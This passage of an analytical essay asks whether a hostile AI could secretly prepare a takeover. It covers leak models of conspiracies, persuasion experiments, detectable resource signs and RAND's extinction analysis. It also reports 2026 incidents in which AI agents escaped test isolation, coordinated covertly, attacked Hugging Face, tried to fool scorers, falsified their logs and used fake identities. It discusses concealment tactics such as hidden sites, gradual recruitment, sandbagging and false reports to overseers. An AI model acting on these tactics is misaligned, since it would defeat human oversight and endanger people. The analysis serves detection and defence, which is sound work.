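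The critic is right about the front man, who would be helping knowingly and would have enough power to ruin the plan. But *AI 2027* describes how an AI could do without one. The ministers and generals who consult Agent-5 for hours a day are loyal to their country, not to the AI, and believe that they are getting good advice. The critic's examples concern leaders who built their own following, which is harder than advising people who already have one.

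### How long can a group keep a secret?

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), David Robert Grimes built a mathematical model of how conspiracies fail. He built it to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but the same math applies to people who knowingly help an AI.

Suppose that *N* people know a secret, and that each has the same small chance *q* of leaking it in any one year, by accident or on purpose. If they act independently, the chance that nobody leaks it in a year is (1 − *q*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. Grimes treats this last figure as the average number of fatal leaks per year. If such leaks happen at random at a steady rate, the chance that the secret gets out within *t* years is

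1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*)),

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

Grimes estimated *q* from three exposed secrets. One was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The others were the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of worthless forensic tests. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved the formula for *q*. PRISM, with 30,000 people and six years, gave 4.09 in a million, and Tuskegee gave almost the same figure. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gave 245 in a million, about 60 times as much. Grimes used the lowest figure so that his assumptions would favour the conspirators. The table applies his formula with both the lowest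 and the highest figures.

| People who know | Time | Chance that the secret gets out, lowest *q* | Chance that the secret gets out, highest *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 years | 0.1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 1,000 | 4 months | 0.1 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 1,000 | 2 years | 0.8 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 4 per cent | 89 per cent |
| 100,000 | 2 years | 49 per cent | 86 per cent |

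*AI 2027* allows at most four months between the first hostile step and the point of no return. Even at the highest leak rate, a thousand people who knew they were helping would probably keep quiet for that long. A slow takeover is more exposed to informers because helpers have more time to change their minds. At the lowest leak rate, however, a thousand people could probably keep the secret for ten years.

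The formula is unreliable for very large groups, because it caps the average at one fatal leak a year. Even if the whole world knew a secret, the formula would give it a 37 per cent chance of surviving for a year. If each person leaked independently, the chance that nobody leaked over *t* years would be (1 − *q*)^(*Nt*), and the 49 per cent in the table would become 56 per cent. For a thousand people at the lowest rate, the two methods give almost the same answer.

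Grimes also made a mistake with groups that change in size. His original graphs showed the chance that a conspiracy had been exposed falling as its members died, which is impossible because exposure can't be undone. A critic in the magazine *Little Atoms* found the error by simulating the model, but thought it did little damage to the conclusions. In a correction published about five weeks after the paper, Grimes confirmed that the formula holds for a constant *N*. When *N* changes, the yearly rate has to be added up over the whole period. An AI's circle of helpers would presumably grow. If it grew steadily from nobody to 1,000 people over ten years, the chance of exposure at the lowest rate would be about 2 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for a constant group of 1,000.

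Any estimate of *q* is less reliable than the formula. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected that Grimes could study only conspiracies that people had discovered. Nobody can count those that are still secret, so the sample may make leaks look more common than they are. Grimes acknowledged this but thought his very high figures for the number of people involved more than made up for it. His 30,000 for PRISM was the NSA's entire staff. If only 1,000 of them knew about the programme, each was about 30 times as likely to leak it as he assumed. These two errors bias *q* in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger.

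Hagen also cites another philosopher, M Dentith, who argues that no conspirator exposed any of Grimes's three secrets. Snowden, the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst and the health official Peter Buxtun, who exposed them, all discovered wrongdoing at the institution where they worked. Grimes counts only people who know the secret, so he would not count an AI's unwitting employees. But an employee who stumbled on the truth might be more willing to report it than an ally who had agreed to the plan.

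The assumption of independence is doubtful too. One defector might encourage others, or frighten them into silence if the defector was harmed. An AI that could read its helpers' messages might notice a doubter before they spoke to anyone. On the other hand, Grimes's figures come from people who kept quiet about their employer's misconduct. People who knew they were helping an AI to subdue humanity would have a stronger reason to confess, but also more to fear.

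Finally, Grimes assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a conspiracy, but his own cases are evidence against this. Hagen recounts that the telephone technician Mark Klein said in 2006 that AT&T was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney also spoke out, but little changed until Snowden produced proof seven years after Klein. The Tuskegee researchers described their study in medical journals, and Buxtun tried several times to expose it before he succeeded in 1972. Hagen concludes that a conspiracy can succeed despite leaks as long as enough people remain ignorant or unconvinced until it has achieved its aim.

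An informer who says an AI is planning to take over the world would have trouble being believed. Screenshots of the AI's instructions might not help much, since anyone can fake one. Even the leaked memo in *AI 2027*, which has technical evidence behind it, does not stop the company.

### A workforce that did not know

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was the largest attempt to keep workers from knowing what they were working on. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each of them to know only what the job required, a practice called compartmentalisation. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women at control panels kept needles within the right range without knowing that the machines were separating uranium. Vice-President Harry Truman did not learn what the project was for until he became president in April 1945.

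*Life* magazine estimated that year that a few dozen people understood the project's full meaning and perhaps a thousand more knew that it involved atoms. These figures may be too low, since scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory discussed the bomb quite freely among themselves. But the estimated chance of exposure still depends heavily on whom one counts. Over three years, Grimes's formula with the lowest leak rate gives 71 per cent for 130,000 people and about 1 per cent for 1,000.

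Manhattan Project security officers investigated more than 1,500 leaks, but the public learned nothing important. The worst leaks were to the Soviet Union. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass passed on secrets from Los Alamos, and Fuchs did not confess until 1950.

Compartmentalisation failed to keep the atomic bomb secret from the Soviet Union, yet the bomb still surprised the people it fell on. Soviet leaders wanted a bomb themselves and had no wish to warn anybody. An informer inside an AI's organisation might likewise tell someone who would rather profit from the secret than publish it, such as a government that wanted the same weapons or a company that wanted the same model.

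The project had advantages that an AI would lack. It was the lawful work of a government at war, so its workers had a patriotic reason not to ask questions, and official censors asked newspapers not to discuss it. An AI's companies would have to rely on ordinary commercial secrecy. That is enough to explain why employees don't know what the next department does, but it doesn't explain why a factory has armed guards.

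But an AI would also have an advantage over Groves. He needed scientists and managers who understood how the pieces fitted together to design a working bomb. An AI's copies could write the specifications, place the orders and check the results themselves, while each human saw only one small job, so there might be no human who knew the plan.

The AI copies would know the plan, though, and they might reveal it too. titotal doubted that a million superintelligences would work together and expected at least some to betray the others in return for help from humanity. Betrayal is more plausible if the plan involves several different models than if it involves copies of one model, which might all have the same goal.

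### Could an AI talk people into it?

There is now some evidence against the critic who doubted in 2022 that an AI could win people over in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. For comparison, some people chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

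To find strong human competitors for the AI, the researchers held a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth to take part. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Compared with the unrelated chats, ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, the tournament's best performers by 7.2, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI by about 13. Among people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of humans.

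In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, to 9.7 points, a change small enough to be chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. The debaters' messages had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half, while the AI normally sent 294 words almost at once.

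This suggests that the AI won by supplying more information in the time available, not by exploiting some hidden weakness in the human mind. But even the slowed-down AI did as well as coached champion debaters, and an AI can hold thousands of conversations at once.

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the AI with 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. They found the AI more than three times as effective at raising real donations to Save the Children.

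None of this shows that an AI could recruit people for a conspiracy. Changing a rating on a policy takes little effort, and most people already approve of giving to a famous charity. Nobody in the experiments had to break the law, deceive friends for months or stay loyal after the conversation ended. The participants had also agreed to take part, whereas a stranger who gets an unexpected message can delete it. This kind of persuasion would probably be more useful for tasks that require no commitment to the AI, such as convincing a minister that a new automation programme is safe or convincing the public that an informer is a crank. The researchers warn that an AI with the wrong goals might influence the people who audit it.

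An accident during a test in July 2026 involved a person who had not agreed to take part. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in August that it had run a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. It invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it.

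The testers had deliberately switched off the safety filters and allowed internet access. The Record reports that this combination is not available to the public. AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The agent was trying to solve the exercise, and there is no sign that it was seeking power or allies.

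The case does show that a current model will use false identities, without anyone suggesting it, to try to turn a person into an unwitting helper. The agent needed only the maintainer's approval, and did not have to win the maintainer's loyalty or reveal what the code was for. The refusal is not very reassuring, because maintainers routinely check other people's code, and one careful maintainer is little evidence of how often such pressure would succeed elsewhere. The maintainer could also refuse without working out that the contributors were an AI.

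Recruiting witting helpers is riskier, because anyone the AI approaches may report it, including people who refuse to help. Grimes's formula leaves out those who refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten accepts and that one in a hundred of those who refuse makes a report that somebody takes seriously. To get 100 helpers, the AI must approach 1,000 people, of whom 900 refuse, and it should expect nine such reports. If it could persuade half the people it approached, it would need to approach only 200, and the expected number of reports would fall to one, with a 37 per cent chance of none.

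An AI could lower the risk of exposure by moving gradually. It might start by paying people for harmless errands, then reveal a little more only to those who hadn't objected to the previous errand. A report of a strange online employer could also get lost among the many reports of ordinary fraud. But moving gradually takes time, and each helper would collect instructions that might later serve as evidence.

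Ordinary employment avoids most of these problems. Someone who turns down a job at an AI's company has nothing to report, and someone who accepts may never learn enough to expose the plan. An AI would therefore do best to hire people openly and use knowing accomplices, if it had any, only in roles where someone must choose to take its side, such as that of an officer deciding whose orders to obey.

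## What signs would preparation leave, and could an AI hide them?

Preparation would leave records even if none of the helpers talked. Banks record payments, grid operators meter electricity, and commercial satellites photograph building sites. But honest companies also need money, chips and land, so many of these records would look the same whether or not an AI was behind them.

The table lists the main resources an AI would gather on a low-tech route. Its entries are guesses about where evidence might appear, since nobody has yet observed an AI attempting this.

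| Resource | Possible sign | Who could see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Steady income in accounts whose real owner nobody can identify | Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, tax authorities | Tax avoidance, ordinary fraud, a successful trading firm |
| Computing | Large rentals by unknown customers, or server activity that doesn't match a company's records | Cloud providers, chip makers, security staff | A new business, a software fault |
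| Electricity | High, constant demand and waste heat at a site with no obvious product | Grid operators, neighbours, satellites with infrared cameras | A data centre or a cryptocurrency mine |
| Robots and factories | More machines, land and materials than known customers need, or unexplained software updates | Suppliers, planning authorities, satellites, robot owners | Investors who expect demand to grow, routine maintenance |
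| Laboratory supplies | Orders or questions that would fit work on a dangerous pathogen | DNA-synthesis firms, laboratory staff, AI companies | Vaccine research |
| Political access | Officials who depend on one AI's advice and remove human checks on it | Colleagues, journalists, auditors | The advice is good, and rivals use it too |

Electricity use is probably the hardest sign to disguise, because nearly all the power a chip uses turns into heat that must be removed. How much this matters depends on scale. Sable, the AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acquires 2,000 GPUs for its own use. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw nearly 3 megawatts, as much as a couple of thousand American homes but less than many ordinary factories. The 200,000 GPUs on which Sable's maker ran it would need about 280 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. Any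 grid operator would notice a new customer of that size, but would probably assume, correctly, that it was building a data centre.

Banks already report more suspicious payments than investigators can follow up. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, so investigators might not get to a report about an AI's account.

Someone can read an entire laboratory request and still not know whether its purpose is hostile. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) describes how Anthropic blocked a request for help with a proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. Anthropic said that such research could lead to better vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. The company could refuse without knowing which purpose the person had in mind, but anyone trying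 to trace a hostile plan from the request would need to know.

Robots could become dangerous without anyone building a suspicious factory. RAND, an American research institute that advises governments on security, has warned policymakers that millions of robots in ordinary use may need only a software update to start serving AI-enabled adversaries. The number of robots would be public for years, but the only hostile sign would be the update, which would reach them in minutes. RAND thinks existing security practices could reduce the danger if people apply them properly.

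Political influence leaves the least physical evidence of any preparation, because it requires no buildings and little electricity. Colleagues could see that a minister consults an AI for hours a day, but in *AI 2027* the colleagues do too, which means the minister wouldn't stand out.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 three RAND researchers, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report on whether AI could kill every human being, not whether it would want to. Catastrophes that left survivors did not count. Michael Vermeer described their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered, and tried to disprove it. They examined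 nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate.

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, but RAND's team expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter even if an AI fired them all. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, RAND considered three ways AI might bring about a nuclear attack. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make them, or it might break into the systems involved. RAND concluded that strict safeguards prevent this at present. According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND also said this could change if AI gains a place in the chain of decisions or unauthorised access to the systems.

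Vermeer and his colleagues could not rule out pathogens as a means of extinction. They thought that several pathogens together could probably kill nearly everyone who caught them. But a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would still have to reach the communities that isolated themselves, while the workers who maintained its power and computers were dying. It would need human help or robots capable of general work for the early steps.

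Heating the climate came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere habitable. The report called this a true extinction threat but said it was unclear what AI would contribute.

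The scenario in which an AI needs 300 megatons of gas would be the hardest to hide. Countries stopped making the refrigerant CFC-11 in 2010 under a worldwide ban, but some factories continued in secret, and annual emissions rose by roughly 13,000 tonnes. Scientists noticed the change at distant monitoring stations and reported it in 2018, about five years after it began. They later traced much of it to eastern China. The AI would need more than 20,000 times that annual increase. It could store the gas until it had enough, which would leave the stations little to measure, but the liquefied gas would fill about twice the volume of America's Strategic Petroleum Reserve.

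The RAND team concluded from the three cases that an AI would need four things to exterminate humanity. It must have that objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep running without human support. The team judged that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

Each requirement gives people something to look for, but some are much easier to observe than others. An AI's objective leaves no physical trace, though researchers might find it by examining the AI. Control over weapons or chemical plants usually begins with a permission or a contract that somebody could check. The ability to run without people would take years to build by most estimates, but honest companies are trying to build it too. Developers can at least test for persuasion and concealment in a laboratory.

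### Extinction is a higher bar than control

The month after RAND's report appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on such dangers, published a rebuttal called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. The Observatory first objected that RAND gave no reason why a very advanced AI would choose only among these three methods. RAND's researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are.

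The Observatory's second objection was that conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI that won control this way could cause human extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. It might not need force if it could manipulate what people read and believe, or steal money and hire them.

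This criticism is right about takeover, which RAND did not set out to study. An AI that only wants control could do without the vast stock of gas and skip the last and hardest part of RAND's scenarios, hunting down survivors after industry has collapsed. So RAND's doubts about extinction are weak evidence about how hard a takeover would be, and people looking for preparations on the scale RAND imagined could miss an AI that needed much less.

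But the Rotterdam example doesn't show that preparation could be small or hidden. The bombs fell on the fifth day of a German invasion, after years of rearmament visible across Europe. The percentage includes only the deaths in one raid, not the army that made further resistance hopeless. The Dutch government also continued from London, and the occupation ended after five years, so the defeat was not irreversible.

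Readers of the rebuttal disagreed about whether it was fair. One thought that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow question, and that bringing in loss of control unfairly changed it. The same reader wanted the Observatory to describe a method that RAND had missed, since even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools. One reply was that a ruler can order some of its subjects to make weapons, for a false reason if necessary, and then use the weapons on everybody. But that reply starts after the AI has taken over, and leaves open how the AI would gain control without attracting attention. Another comment was that RAND had overestimated how much robots must improve, because existing drones might be able to spread a disease.

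### How preparation could stay hidden

Human allies could hold an AI headquarters in their own names, as Karnofsky suggests in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. The AIs could also spread across several headquarters. A very large number of AIs can fit into a small space, possibly underground, so outsiders could not judge the threat by the size of the site.

Karnofsky also expects most hostile AIs to behave well until they have a real chance of winning. He compares them to people before a revolution, who avoid hopeless attacks on the government but quickly start fighting once they see that others will join them. The Iranian revolution gives this some support. In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not even in a pre-revolutionary situation, and the shah fled five months later. Intelligence officers could not observe what millions of Iranians were thinking. AI developers may be in a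 better position, because they can examine a model's internal states, compare thousands of copies and read messages between them. If these methods worked reliably, a group of AIs would find it harder than a group of people to hide a shared intention.

An AI could also conceal its ability. When Sable declines to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it looks to outsiders like an honest failure at a famously hard problem. According to passages that AI in Context quotes from the book, Sable's developer had tested its safeguards against escape on earlier models, but those models did not think the way Sable comes to think. A safeguard that works on known models may therefore fail on the first dangerous one.

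For now, AI seems to lack the skills it would need to take over. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Progress in these skills could be an early warning sign, but an AI that was good at hiding its actions might deliberately do badly on tests of that skill.

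People might also rely on AI for the information that would expose it. If AI systems keep the accounts, inspect satellite pictures and summarise security logs, a hostile one could report that nothing was wrong. The usual precedent is Stuxnet, the worm that fed false readings to technicians at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant.

Stuxnet could not hide the centrifuges it broke, however. International inspectors recorded that Iran had taken about a thousand centrifuges out of service around the start of 2010, though they did not know why. In June that year, an antivirus company in Belarus found the worm while examining a customer's computers elsewhere in Iran that kept restarting. The worm deceived people who relied on the plant's own instruments, but the inspectors and the antivirus company had other evidence.

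A hostile AI would have the same difficulty as long as people kept some sources of information it did not control. Early in a takeover there would be many, including electricity meters, customs records, visiting inspectors and rival companies' software. In the story in which AI advisers slowly gain power over every large company and army, the AIs have subverted nearly all of these sources by the end. False information therefore protects an AI better once it has great influence than while it is still gathering its first resources.

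### What secrecy costs

Each of these methods makes the AI slower or weaker than it would be in the open. In the book, Sable thinks for 16 hours one night on 200,000 GPUs. The same number of calculations would take about 67 days on its 2,000 private GPUs. The real delay might be longer, because Sable becomes cleverer when more chips work together. If an AI underperforms, its developer may also retrain it or replace it with a rival's model, and officials have little reason to trust it with important work.

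Splitting the work among many sites makes each one less conspicuous but gives investigators more chances to find one. Suppose each site has a 1 per cent chance each year that an inspector discovers what it is for. An AI with one site would probably remain hidden for decades, while an AI with a hundred would have a 63 per cent chance of having at least one discovered within a year. A discovery would not have to ruin the plan if the sites held no information about each other, but sites that cannot communicate are less useful.

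Kokotajlo faced the same choice between speed and secrecy when he argued with titotal in defense of nanotechnology. He kept his short timetable for an automated laboratory and did not insist that the work would be covert. An AI that had to hide from its own government as well as foreign ones would have far fewer laboratories, workers and machines.

For growing factories, though, greater speed can mean less warning. Suppose a hidden robot economy doubles at regular intervals, people notice it at one-eighth of the size it needs, and the point of no return comes when it reaches full size. People would then have three doubling times of warning. In the story of the secretly captured country, where the economy must double about every eight weeks, that is about 24 weeks. With the yearly doubling that Binder estimated for a fully automated economy, it is three years.

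If people noticed a build-up at one-sixteenth of its full size instead of one-eighth, they would gain only one more doubling time of warning. Better surveillance therefore adds a lot of warning if the build-up is slow and little if it is fast. Critics can fairly say that ordinary factories would give more notice than nanotechnology, because factories multiply much more slowly.

An AI could also wait for the world's supply of chips to grow. If it never used more than one chip in a thousand, it could double its hidden computing each time the supply doubled, without becoming any more conspicuous. But while it waited, developers might find better ways of detecting it or train a rival that overtook it.

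### Why a flagged site would usually be innocent

Regulators might try to find an AI's sites by checking all new computing sites, but this could go wrong. Suppose that one site in 10,000 is a front for an AI, and that a check flags 90 per cent of the fronts and only 1 per cent of the honest sites. These numbers are invented, and a check this accurate would be a remarkable achievement.

Among a million sites, 100 would be fronts, and the check would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 honest sites. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged sites, or about 0.9 per cent, would be fronts. A flagged site would be about 90 times as likely to be a front as a site picked at random, but almost all flagged sites would still be honest because fronts are so rare.

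A second check helps enormously if it is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first.

| Checks that flag the site | Fronts flagged, out of 100 | Honest sites flagged, out of 999,900 | Chance that a flagged site is a front |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9 per cent |
| Two | 81 | About 100 | 45 per cent |
| Three | 73 | About 1 | 99 per cent |

The drawback is that more fronts escape. Nineteen of the 100 fronts pass at least one of the two checks, and 27 pass at least one of three. If all 100 belonged to one AI, investigators might be able to trace the fronts that escaped through the ones they caught. If the fronts belonged to different AIs, some would probably remain undetected.

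Independence is the hard condition to meet. If the first check looks for companies with untraceable owners and the second for unusual payments, a business that avoids tax might well fail both. If the second check flagged half of the honest sites that the first had flagged, about 5,000 would remain alongside the 81 fronts, and only 1.6 per cent of the sites that failed both checks would be fronts. A hostile AI could also tamper with the records that both checks use, so that its own sites passed. Checks that rely on different kinds of evidence, such as bank records and heat, would be harder to defeat together than two reviews of the same paperwork.

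Nobody knows the true proportion of fronts either, and it may well be zero now. If it were one in a million, a site flagged by two independent checks would have only a 0.8 per cent chance of being a front, about the same as a site flagged by a single check in the first example.

How people should respond to an alarm depends on how much work or harm the response would involve. With one check, inspectors would have to visit about 112 sites for each front they found, which is a lot of work but worth doing if a front could lead to an AI takeover. Closing or bombing every flagged site would be much harder to justify, because more than half of the targets would be innocent even after two checks. Given the low base rate, a first sign is enough to justify an inspection but not an attack. The low base rate also helps a patient AI whose sites can survive an inspection, because inspectors who have found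 nothing at a hundred sites may not look very hard at the next.

### Two programmes that states tried to hide

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories that officially did civilian biotechnology. It secretly developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. By common estimates it employed at least 30,000 people, many of whom did not know its full purpose.

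Foreign governments had an important clue in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The laboratory was part of the same weapons effort as Biopreparat, though it did not belong to that organization. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government accused them of lying, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the argument went on for more than a decade.

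The network had operated for about fifteen years when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and exposed it. When American and British inspectors toured four of its sites in January 1991, their hosts still insisted that the work was defensive. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992.

Natanz stayed secret from the public for a much shorter time, about two years. Iran began building it around 2000, with two large underground halls intended for about 50,000 centrifuges. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile announced the site at a press conference in Washington. Western intelligence agencies had probably found it already, and in December an American research institute published satellite photographs. Iran did not announce that it had enriched uranium there until April 2006.

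Biopreparat may have stayed secret longer because suspicions about sites like its own would more often be false alarms. Its buildings resembled those of a medical industry, and some of them really did make medicines. Factories buried under thick concrete are rare, and foreign agencies already suspected Iran of wanting a bomb, so they had good reason to take a single photograph seriously. An AI's data centre would be more like one of Biopreparat's sites, because honest companies build many similar ones and investigators might have no particular suspect.

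A state can hide things in ways that most AIs could not. The Soviet Union controlled its borders, newspapers and police, and its scientists could not resign and call a reporter. An AI that worked through private companies in an open country would have to satisfy tax inspectors, building inspectors and employees who were free to leave. Only an AI that had captured a government would have the Soviet Union's advantages. But an AI might have no human manager like Pasechnik who knew enough to expose it.

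The effort at Natanz continued after it was discovered. The discovery led to inspections, sanctions, Stuxnet, a 2015 agreement that limited enrichment, and Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025, almost 23 years after the press conference. By then Iran had enriched uranium to a level fairly close to weapons grade but had not built a bomb. The outside world had time to respond slowly because each step towards a bomb took years and needed equipment that others could count, block or destroy. It would also have time against an AI that still had to build its own factories, but not against one that only had to send new instructions to robots people had already bought.

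## Have warning signs from AI systems been noticed and acted on in time?

The outside world had more than twenty years to deal with Natanz. It might have far less time to deal with an AI that was preparing a takeover, so it matters how quickly people react to a sign as well as how early the sign appears. Suppose that people take a time *n* to notice a sign once it is there to be seen, a further time *u* to understand what it means, and a further time *r* to respond effectively. The warning helps only if

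*n* + *u* + *r* < *p* − *s*,

where the right-hand side is the warning window, from the first noticeable sign to the point of no return.

Until recently, people could only guess how long it would take to notice that an AI was doing something it shouldn't, work out what was going on and stop it. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, repeatedly got into systems they had no permission to enter. The dates of these incidents give a rough idea of how long people take to respond.

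### Two months of signs at OpenAI

The best-documented incident is the attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack and had meant to keep them off the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first signs to about two months before the attack.

By 13 May, agents that should have been isolated from each other during training had improvised a message board to communicate. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and connecting to the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded a shared internal service, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline the same day,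 fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July.

The agents found another way out on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face ended the attack itself two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but it did not know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alarm went off at OpenAI, and on 20 July its investigators connected the two cases, partly because both companies had found the same stolen login details. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another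 version from the same family.

If we count from 13 May, people took 13 days to notice the messages, another 55 to understand that the agents were working together to attack outside companies, and five more to stop the main model. Those 73 days would fit within the warning window of at most four months in *AI 2027*, but not if events in that scenario moved five times faster and left only about 24 days.

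It took most of the 73 days to understand what was happening. Staff noticed something wrong three times before the attack, and the third time they acted within hours. But they were repairing a piece of software, and those in charge of incident response did not yet realise that agents were using it to organise. OpenAI admits that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Anyone who had understood the messages on 26 May would have had more than six weeks to prevent the attack. Waiting for the attack itself would have been too late, because OpenAI did not know for over a week that its own agents were responsible.

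Even then, OpenAI knew whose agents they were but not everything they had been trying to do. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They published this on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI made the connection. The records were so long that the investigators had to have other AI agents read much of them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

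Cotra (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents had organised in large teams, and that most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Before the investigation, she had assumed that a few agents escaped separately and wanted to steal the test's answers. On the second-to-last day, the investigators discovered that agents had been trying to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records they examined contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale.

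The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. But human investigators read the same records, so an AI trying to hide from people could make *u* much longer than it was here.

### How long did other incidents take to come out?

Hugging Face had detected and announced the attack, which probably helped OpenAI find the cause. Other incidents took longer to surface. OpenAI's agents got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. Around 19 September Google confirmed an incident from a test in May. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the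 US State Department between May and August, also during testing.

| Incident | First known action | When the developer knew | When the public or a government heard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 10 days until OpenAI spoke |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September | 84 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April | By 30 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 days |
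| Test incident (Google) | May | By about 19 September | About 19 September | About 16 to 20 weeks |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May | No date given | By 17 October | At most about 24 weeks |

A larger collection of incidents shows a similar pattern. Manifold Security, which sells protection against misbehaving agents, has listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents did harm that their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), the median time from an agent's first action to a company's disclosure was 70 days.

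These delays overstate how long the developers took to notice. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew for between 10 and 40 days before it told the government, and it may have been fixing the problem in the meantime. But a government can't respond to a problem it hasn't heard about, and neither can a rival company whose agents might be doing the same thing.

When companies do disclose an incident, they often leave out what an outsider would need to understand it. Manifold found that only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and only 12 per cent identified the exact model and version. An outsider would usually lack the facts needed to tell whether incidents at different companies had a common cause.

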